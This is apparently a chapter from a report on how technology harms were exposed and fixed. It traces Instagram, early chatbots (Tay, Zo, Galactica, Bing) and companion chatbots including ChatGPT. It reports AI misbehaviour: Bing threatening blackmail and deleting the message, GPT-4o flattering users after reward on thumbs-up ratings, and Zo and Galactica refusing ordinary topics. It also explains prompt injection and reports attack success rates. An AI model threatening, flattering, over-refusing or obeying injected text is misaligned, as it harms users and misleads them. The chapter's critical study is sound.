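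Holt (2026) reports in *Meta's latest teen safety commitments are US-only (for now)* that the new limits apply only in the United States, though the British government wants them too. Florida and New Mexico are not parties to the settlement. If Meta keeps its old settings in either state, researchers could compare teenagers there with similar teenagers elsewhere.

The five-part record for this case is as follows:

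1. **First public evidence:** The British survey of 2017 was an early warning. The leaked research of September 2021 was the first public evidence that the company had found a problem itself.
2. **First fix:** Instagram began testing hidden likes in 2019 and made them optional in May 2021. Broad default protections for teenagers arrived with Teen Accounts in September 2024, five years after the slide about body image.
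3. **Measured change:** The trial of hidden likes showed no overall improvement in well-being. Meta reports that Teen Accounts reduced unwanted contact and sensitive content, but has not published the data. Nobody has yet measured the effect of the 2026 settlement.
4. **Pressure:** Litigation produced the mandatory time limits and hidden likes. Press coverage and the threat of regulation probably explain most of the earlier changes, although the first trial of hidden likes came before the leak.
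5. **Whether it lasted:** It is too early to tell. Most of the terms run until August 2036, but without the rivals the daily limit and night block could end by early 2032.

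## Early chatbots from ELIZA to Bing

The faults of early chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, usually became public within days, whereas evidence about Instagram's effect on teenagers built up over years. Users could read a chatbot's faults on the screen and post copies. Makers often responded just as fast, by withdrawing or restricting the product. Later chatbots produced much less abuse and somewhat fewer false statements, but no maker has found a reliable way to stop them from following instructions hidden in the text they read.

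### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program scanned each sentence for keywords and applied a rule for the most important one. For "I am very unhappy these days", a rule could match "I am", keep whatever followed, and produce "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" If the program found no keyword, it could print a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

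Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and people made the same assumption about ELIZA. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes how students and colleagues told it their personal problems and still felt close to it after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

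Weizenbaum had already warned in the 1966 paper of "a certain danger" in how easily a program could create the illusion of understanding. A decade later he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a remark quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, by contrast, expected computer therapy to work well because patients would struggle to tell it from the human kind, and the AI researcher John McCarthy argued that it would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum's anecdotes don't show whether confiding in ELIZA hurt people or helped them.

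Joseph Weizenbaum named ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle in *Pygmalion* to emphasise that its users could improve it step by step. But improving its conversation would only strengthen the illusion that it understood them. In 2014 Microsoft released XiaoIce, a chatbot for the Chinese market. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a newspaper account that people turned to XiaoIce after a broken heart or a lost job and often told it "I love you". Makers had little commercial reason to remove an attachment that brought users back, and emotional dependence became a much larger concern with later companion chatbots.

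### Tay and Zo

Microsoft released Tay, an English-speaking chatbot, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users quickly got it to deny the Holocaust and promote Hitler (Bloomberg, *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*). Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, and two days after the launch its head of research said the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

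Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a "critical oversight". Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* identifies two weaknesses in Tay, which absorbed new material from users immediately and had a function that repeated whatever a user told it to. Pandorabots, a rival company, required a human supervisor to approve anything its chatbots learned in one conversation before they could use it in all the others. Its chief executive said organised trolls had tried and failed to corrupt one of them. She was praising her own product, but the precaution is simple, and Microsoft could have taken it before releasing Tay to the public.

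Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, the company accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing, and the chatbot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Tay's intended successor, Zo, appeared on the messaging app Kik on December 5, 2016 (TechCentral.ie, *Microsoft's new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn't always make sense*, 2016). It would not discuss politics, Brexit or Black Lives Matter. This reduced the risk of another Tay, but a Quartz writer who tested Zo for more than a year found that it also turned away people who had said nothing offensive. Zo responded with sympathy to "I get bullied sometimes", but when the writer added "for being Muslim", it said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but not a mention of church on Sunday.

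A filter that reacts to words will make this mistake constantly, because most people who mention a religion aren't attacking it. If 10,000 messages mention Islam and 100 of them are attempts to provoke abuse, refusing every message stops all 100 but also blocks 9,900 ordinary ones. A filter that judged each message correctly 95% of the time would let five provocations through but block only 495 ordinary messages. Microsoft would have needed software that could judge context, which was hard to build in 2016. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) traced chatbots' difficulty with race to biased databases, language software that focused on syntax, and the opacity of deep learning.

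Zo's filter also missed some of what it was supposed to catch. BuzzFeed News reporters got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", an error Microsoft said it had since corrected, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. After Quartz asked for comment in July 2018, Microsoft softened Zo's responses to a few blocked words, so that Zo first tried to change the subject instead of rejecting the user. Most of the blocks were still in place 19 months after launch. Microsoft had applied the lesson about abuse from Tay, but in a way that mainly disadvantaged users from the groups Tay had insulted.

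### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a large language model, on November 15, 2022. Such models are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words, and Galactica's training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised that it could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists soon found that it produced fluent falsehoods that sounded authoritative, and Meta closed the public demonstration after three days.

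Galactica could invent scientific findings, and it also shared Zo's fault of blocking legitimate topics. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that Galactica's filters rejected requests about racism and AIDS, both ordinary subjects of research.

Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, later said Meta had closed the demonstration so that nobody would be misled into relying on it. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*, she said that Galactica had been a research project, that Meta had misjudged people's expectations, and that it had since learned to publish guidance on responsible use. She also said Galactica made things up less often than other models of the time. If so, the public rejected a model that was more accurate than its competitors, because Meta had offered it for work in which accuracy mattered most.

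These lessons concerned how to release a model rather than how to make it truthful. When Meta released its next model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. Someone leaked the model online a week later. Galactica's code had also remained available after its demonstration closed, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Once other people have downloaded a model, a company can't withdraw it by switching off the chatbot on its own servers.

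OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica closed. ChatGPT had the same tendency to state falsehoods confidently, which OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement and called challenging to fix. ChatGPT nevertheless reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Its success despite a fault that had hurt Galactica can't have given makers a strong incentive to wait for a solution.

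### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened a chatbot for its Bing search engine, running on an OpenAI model, to a wider group of users on February 7, 2023. The company had prepared more carefully than it had for Tay. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes tests of the underlying model from late summer 2022, in which staff deliberately tried to produce harmful responses, followed by several rounds of tests on the product itself. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, checked users' messages and the chatbot's replies. People had to join a waiting list to use the chatbot.

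Within days, users were publishing hostile conversations with the chatbot. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, that it compared a journalist to Hitler. It told a user that it could blackmail and ruin him, then deleted the message, according to the AI Incident Database. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described a long exchange in which it declared its love for him and tried to persuade him that he didn't love his wife.

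After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the trouble tended to come in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model copied the user's tone. Like OpenAI, Microsoft defended learning from public use, arguing that "this can't be done solely in the lab".

But Microsoft had already had a warning from a user in India, where it had quietly tested the chatbot. In November 2022, 76 days before the wider launch, the user posted a strikingly similar conversation in a public support forum. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, guessed that the complaint was so bizarre that nobody passed it on to the right team. If so, the early release revealed the fault, but Microsoft failed to learn from it until journalists ran into the same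 problem.

Around February 17, a day after Roose's column, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It also cut off conversations about the chatbot's feelings. In a follow-up post, Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The limit was crude, and users complained. Microsoft raised it to six turns within days and promised longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. To allow longer chats safely, it needed to deal with the model's confusion. The model received the user's message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's instructions and text from web pages all together. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, told Willison that long, strange exchanges could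 confuse the model about who had said what, until it began predicting the user's next line instead of answering.

In late February Microsoft began to tag each kind of text so that the model could tell them apart. It had to do this before it could raise the turn limit again, according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). An April update made the chatbot refuse fewer requests, Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Upgrade v98 Rolling Out Reducing Refusals & Disengagements* (2023) reports. Microsoft therefore corrected its overcaution much faster than it had with Zo. By June 1 the limit was 30 turns, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. In September Parakhin said that almost nobody reached the limit and that it now served mainly to slow down automated use, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

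Microsoft's handling of Bing's chatbot is probably the best example among the early chatbots of iterative deployment working as its defenders describe. Microsoft contained the harm with a blunt restriction while engineers found a more precise fix, then relaxed it. However, Microsoft's account of its safety work describes how it measured harmful replies but does not give their rate before and after the changes. The fix was also incomplete, because in February 2024 users of Copilot, the renamed chatbot, again published hostile replies. Microsoft said that people had deliberately provoked the replies, and it strengthened its filters.

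### Abuse, falsehood and untrusted text

Tay, Galactica and Bing had different faults, and the makers of later models have had very different success with each.

Abusive output has fallen the most. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, on a standard set of prompts, GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%. Developers train models on human judgments of good and bad answers and use filters to catch some of the abuse that remains. But the improvement depends on developers continuing to want it. In July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on X, telling it, among other things, to reflect the tone of the posts it answered. Grok then praised Hitler in public replies. xAI said the faulty update was active for 16 hours, the same length of time that Tay lasted.

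Progress on false statements has been less steady. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions on a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But OpenAI found that GPT-5, released that August, was about 45% less likely than GPT-4o to make a factual error when answering typical ChatGPT requests with web search on.

Another OpenAI comparison from 2025 shows where some of the improvement came from. The test consists of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, so its error rates are much higher than in everyday use:

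| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers, but it was wrong about a third as often because it declined to answer half the questions. This helps anyone who might have believed the false answers. In 2023, Parakhin had told Willison that a chatbot can avoid inventing things by constantly answering "I don't know", but that users find this very boring. A company that wants a popular product therefore has to decide how often its users will accept that answer.

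Mixing instructions with untrusted text has proved the hardest flaw to correct. A language model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. If someone hides an instruction in the page, the model may follow it, an attack known as prompt injection. Researchers demonstrated this against Bing's chatbot in 2023. Tags like Microsoft's make the sources easier to distinguish, but they don't force the model to ignore commands from untrusted ones. Conventional software can often keep commands and data strictly apart, but this is much harder for a chatbot, which has to interpret the words on a page to summarise it.

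Newer models resist these attacks better. In November 2025, Anthropic tested attacks on its Claude models as they operated a web browser. The attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with older safeguards and 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer ones. Both the model and the safeguards had changed, so the comparison can't show which helped more.

On a separate, broader test, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 about 5% of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time with ten, and 63% of the time with a hundred. Attackers can usually try again, so a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection. A successful attack can also do more harm than in 2023, when a hijacked Bing could mislead the person reading its reply. A hijacked agent with access to someone's email could send messages or give away private files. OpenAI wrote in December 2025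 that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely to ever be completely solved.

### The five-part record

Bad publicity prompted most of the first fixes, and it mattered to the companies mainly because they were competing for users and reputation. No court or regulator visibly forced any of these fixes.

| | ELIZA | Tay | Galactica | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public evidence | 1966, in Weizenbaum's own paper | March 2016, within a day of launch | November 2022, within three days of launch | November 2022, in a support forum; widely known by mid-February 2023 |
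| First fix | None | Withdrawal after 16 hours; Zo then avoided whole subjects | Demonstration closed after three days; access to Llama limited to researchers | Turn limits ten days after the wider launch, then tags about a week later |
| Measured change | None | Tay's abuse stopped; no published rate for Zo | No measured fall in falsehoods from Meta's changes | No published rate of hostile replies |
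| Pressure | None | Competition, through bad publicity | Competition, through criticism from scientists | Competition, through bad publicity and users' demand for longer chats |
| Whether it lasted | Later makers kept the effect | Largely, across the industry, though Grok produced similar abuse in 2025 | Later models make fewer false statements, with setbacks | In part; hostile replies reappeared in 2024, and prompt injection remains unsolved |

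## Companion chatbots and ChatGPT

ELIZA did little more than rearrange its users' own words, but people still confided in it. The companion chatbots of the 2020s talk fluently, remember earlier conversations and play the part of a friend or lover at any hour. Some users have become emotionally dependent on them, and some chatbots have given dangerous replies to people considering suicide. ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant, has had both problems. It has also shown sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

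In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an extremely sycophantic update to ChatGPT within days. But GPT-4o, the underlying model, stayed in use for another nine months, partly because people had grown fond of it.

### Replika and the Italian order

Luka, a San Francisco company, released Replika in 2017. Users design a companion and talk to it as a friend or, if they pay, as a romantic partner. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said that Replika endangered children and emotionally fragile people. It also said that the app had no real age check, since new users gave only a name, an email address and a gender.

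Within days, Replika's companions began refusing erotic conversation in Italy and elsewhere. The timing suggests the order contributed, though it didn't require Luka to change anything outside Italy. Many users reacted as if a partner had rejected them, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. In late March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February 1.

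Samsung could withdraw the Galaxy Note 7's battery without users missing it, but people who are attached to a chatbot can experience a correction as a loss. A sudden fix may therefore cause some of the distress it was supposed to prevent. Delaying the fix doesn't help, because more people become attached in the meantime. Users' attachment seems to be another source of the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

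It is also unclear how much harm companions do on average. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and people whom Replika had harmed may have already stopped using it. In a four-week experiment that OpenAI ran with MIT in 2025, the participants who chose to use ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but lonely people may use it more.

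The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that Replika's age checks were still deficient more than two years after it first complained about them.

### Character.AI and the Garcia lawsuit

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to characters that other users have created, many of them taken from fiction. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to KPUG 1170, a local radio station, she alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death.

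On the day of the lawsuit, Character.AI announced new protections, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when they mention self-harm. It later added a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, which took her case further than the family's case in *Modisette v. Apple*. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was not yet prepared to accept that those words were speech.

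More families sued, and on October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, and the full ban took effect on November 25, thirteen months after Garcia's lawsuit. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

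Ending a feature for minors is a much stronger measure than offering parental controls. It also put few of the company's users at risk of leaving, since by its own account fewer than 10% were under 18. Nobody has published evidence of whether teenagers are better off. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* warns that some teenagers may move to services with fewer protections. After American states required pornography sites to check ages, some users disguised their location and others switched to sites that ignored the law.

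### How an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the update that went wrong.

To train such an update, OpenAI has the model write replies to a prompt and scores them with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

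An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs-up signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has a fifth of the total weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it has two-fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and the model learns to flatter users even though their taste for flattery hasn't changed.

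The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied mainly on the same kind of user approval that had distorted the model's training. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

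The rest happened quickly:

- **April 24–25:** OpenAI released the update to all users. ChatGPT began to praise bad ideas, validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions.
- **April 27:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm.
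- **April 28:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A full reversal within five days of release is impressive for a product of that size. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the numbers look good. Public use had revealed a fault that OpenAI missed, which is roughly what the company predicts in its defence of iterative deployment.

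Still, OpenAI could have known what to look for. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to have deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had already shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so it was foreseeable that rewarding a model for people's approval would encourage flattery.

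### The longer history of GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update. He had therefore been using the earlier GPT-4o, the kind of model the rollback restored.

His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. They say he told ChatGPT that only it knew about his suicide attempts, and that it thanked him for his trust (eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*). OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a dangerous conversation. On the day of the lawsuit, when GPT-4o had been in public use for fifteen months, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

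OpenAI added new protections over the next year. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and added rules for users under 18 when it released GPT-5.2 in December. In *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, Curry (2025) attributes the December rules to growing outside pressure. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from when they use ChatGPT, the topics they discuss and similar signals. On August 18, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of default restrictions and study features.

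Parental controls don't protect a teenager whose parents never link an account, but age prediction could protect even a child who claims to be an adult.

OpenAI also published some rare figures on distress. In October 2025 it estimated how many of its users showed signs of crisis in a given week, and reported how an updated GPT-5 handled difficult test conversations:

| Subject | Share of weekly users | Bad replies, compared with GPT-4o | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard, GPT-5 before and after the update |
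|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates are rough. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time.

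The improvement is large, but ChatGPT has also grown, from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than a billion by September 2026. If conversations about suicide grew in proportion and the share of bad replies fell by 52%, the total number of bad replies would be 2 × 0.48 = 0.96 times its earlier level, so growth could have cancelled out nearly all of the improvement. The true total could be well above or below this, because models released since October 2025 may have done better and difficult test conversations may not represent ordinary ones.

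Some users did not want the safer models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within about a day. Some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite more protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which was probably several hundred thousand people.

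Their preference was not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. Companies competing for users therefore have a reason to keep some sycophancy, but not so much that people notice and mock it, as they did in April 2025.

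### What outside testers found

OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies in its tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. GPT-5 also scored as much safer than GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench, an independent test that simulates long conversations with a suggestible user.

Results on crisis replies were more mixed. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies to be dangerous. OpenAI responded that some conversations begin innocently and "can shift into more sensitive territory" (FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*). That October the group tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 43% of GPT-4o's replies and 53% of GPT-5's to be harmful.

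OpenAI objected that the group had tested the underlying model before the October update and without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. Both objections are fair, but by OpenAI's own figures, the original GPT-5 met the company's standard in only 27% of the difficult conversations about psychosis and mania. The group was therefore probably right that the new model was not yet safer in every respect.

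Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, worked with Stanford psychiatrists that autumn to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that all four handled explicit mentions of suicide better than before but often missed signs of other mental health conditions. Good single replies were misleading because performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, which resemble how teenagers use chatbots, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025). Meta replied that the test predated important updates (Education Week (2025)), though companies that revise their models every few months can say this about almost any outside test.

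The group's new Youth AI Safety Institute avoided this problem by testing before and after a release. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written when OpenAI announced the product, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of separate protections but wanted evidence that they worked. The institute had already run its tests on teenagers' accounts that summer, and it repeated them after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, gives the results for 201 prompts that psychiatrists had decided in advance should lead to an offer of help.

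The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The share that offered any resource, such as a hotline or a doctor, fell from 77% to 74%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The drop in replies offering any resource was only about six replies and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline mentions, about 20 replies, is less likely to be chance, but a change in the underlying model between the two rounds, rather than the new teen settings, could have caused it.

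These results look worse than OpenAI's 91% but cover a wider range of conditions. On suicide and self-harm alone, ChatGPT offered some resource in 88% of replies in both rounds, close to the company's figure. The two measures differ, since a reply can be sensible without naming a hotline. The institute's clinicians judged much of the content sound, and some of it better than before. Outsiders and the company seem to agree that ChatGPT usually responds acceptably to explicit talk of suicide. The larger gaps are in its responses to conditions such as mania and psychosis, where hotline referrals fell sharply.

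The promised safety features did worse than the replies:

- **Alerts to parents:** Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. OpenAI explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours first, but some of them had been. Older test accounts did produce a few alerts.
- **Age prediction:** Testers posed as young teenagers for seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, using about 1,000 prompts. ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version, even after they gave their age as 13.
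- **Friend-like behaviour:** In most cases ChatGPT responded to 168 prompts about friendship and feelings much as it had before the launch, although OpenAI had said it should not encourage emotional dependence.

The last finding depends on a strict standard: the institute counted replies in which ChatGPT claimed a favourite colour, which is far from making a child dependent. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute's funders include makers of products it evaluates. The institute also let OpenAI check a draft for errors, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the industry. Chakarian (2026) noted in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI had also just released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

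### Lawsuits, state laws and the promised report

American regulators began with an inquiry on September 11, 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. Such an inquiry can lead to a report or an enforcement case, but it doesn't require a company to change its product.

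California went further with a companion-chatbot law that the governor signed in October 2025 and that took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users, and must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

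The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. More referrals could mean better detection or more users in distress, and ChatGPT's 27 unnecessary referrals in response to 30 prompts about attention disorders would count as successes. The law's extra protections for minors apply only when the company knows a user's age, so a company with weak age checks has fewer duties.

Australia, the European Union, Britain and several American states are also writing rules for companion chatbots, but the United States has no federal framework, according to IAPP's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*. Broadband Breakfast's *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* describes competing bills in Congress, some of which would ban certain chatbots for minors, while others would give parents more oversight or require privacy safeguards.

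Opponents of strict rules point to what teenagers would lose. Nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or similar purposes in a given week, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wants laws to address conversations about suicide but opposes time limits and age checks for everyone, and it advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". The benefits are a good reason not to ban general chatbots for teenagers, but a much weaker reason to allow romantic role-play or unreliable alerts, since neither helps with schoolwork.

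The courts have put more direct pressure on OpenAI. By December 2026, a Lebanese father's claim over his son's suicide was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Eight state attorneys general also sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August.

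Two weeks later, on October 30, OpenAI announced a community safety report and more protections for teenagers. ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and it would be able to end a conversation with anyone who seemed fixated on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said its age prediction system now keeps checking for new signs that a user is under 18. The institute had published its criticism of age prediction three weeks earlier.

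OpenAI has not yet published the report. It promised the first edition for early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company has not committed to any particular measures. The announcement gave only one number, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months, with no earlier figure for comparison. The report will also concentrate on violence, so it may include little about suicide or dependence. It would be far more useful if OpenAI published every new model's results on the same test, along with the number of conversations that went badly.

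Wood, who studied the effects of Britain's design code, suggested in 2026 that lawsuits and American state laws may have driven AI services to act. LSE adds that gaps in regulation often leave chatbot companies to set their own standards. The dates support Wood's view about lawsuits. OpenAI released parental controls a month after the Raines sued and two weeks before California's governor signed the companion-chatbot law, although the company may have anticipated the law. But lawsuits can't explain everything, because OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 before the Raines sued.

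### The five-part record

| | Replika | Character.AI | GPT-4o's April 2025 update | ChatGPT in crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public evidence | By early 2023 | October 2024, in Garcia's lawsuit | Within days of release | By August 2025, from outside tests and the Raine lawsuit |
| First fix | Erotic chat removed in February 2023, then restored for existing users | Pop-ups in October 2024; open-ended chat ended for minors in November 2025 | New instructions within three days, full rollback within five | Parental controls in September 2025, then an updated GPT-5 in October |
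| Measured change | None published; the fix distressed some users | None published | No published rate for the update itself; OpenAI's tests later showed less sycophancy in GPT-5 | OpenAI reports 39% to 52% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o; outside results are mixed |
| Pressure | Probably regulation | Litigation, with new laws in prospect | The company's own engineering, hastened by users' ridicule | Mainly litigation, with some engineering beforehand and state laws afterwards |
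| Whether it lasted | In part; Italy still found the age checks deficient in 2025 | Too early to tell | Yes for that version, though milder sycophancy remains common | Unclear; replies named fewer hotlines in autumn 2026 than that summer |

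## Which pressures worked, how fast and for how long

OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT within five days. The phone industry had until 2008 to make half its digital models work with hearing aids, 13 years after advocates petitioned for a change. The table below combines records from the earlier sections to help find reasons for such differences. It leaves out ELIZA because nobody tried to correct its effect on users.

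| Case | First public evidence | First fix | Measured change | Main pressure | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone cloning | 1990 | Authentication in new phones, 1995 | Fraud losses more than halved, 1996–1998 | Engineering | Yes |
| Galaxy Note 7 fires | August 2016 | Exchange after two weeks; full recall in October | 97% response to the American recall | Several at once | Yes, for this model |
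| Phone theft | 2002 | Blocklists, 2002; Activation Lock, 2013 | iPhone thefts down 25% to 40% in two American cities, partly because of the lock | Engineering and the threat of regulation | In part; thefts later rose in Britain |
| Hearing-aid interference | By 1995 | Compatible models under a 2003 rule | No direct measure of the interference users heard | Regulation | Yes; the rule is still in force |
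| Phone use while driving | Experiments from 1969; crash data in 1997 | Apple's optional driving mode, 2017 | No clear fall in deaths | Recommendations, but nothing binding on makers | No correction yet |
| YouTube's conspiracy videos | 2017 | Text boxes, 2018; fewer recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations down about two-thirds from their peak, then a partial rebound | Advertisers and the threat of regulation | In part |
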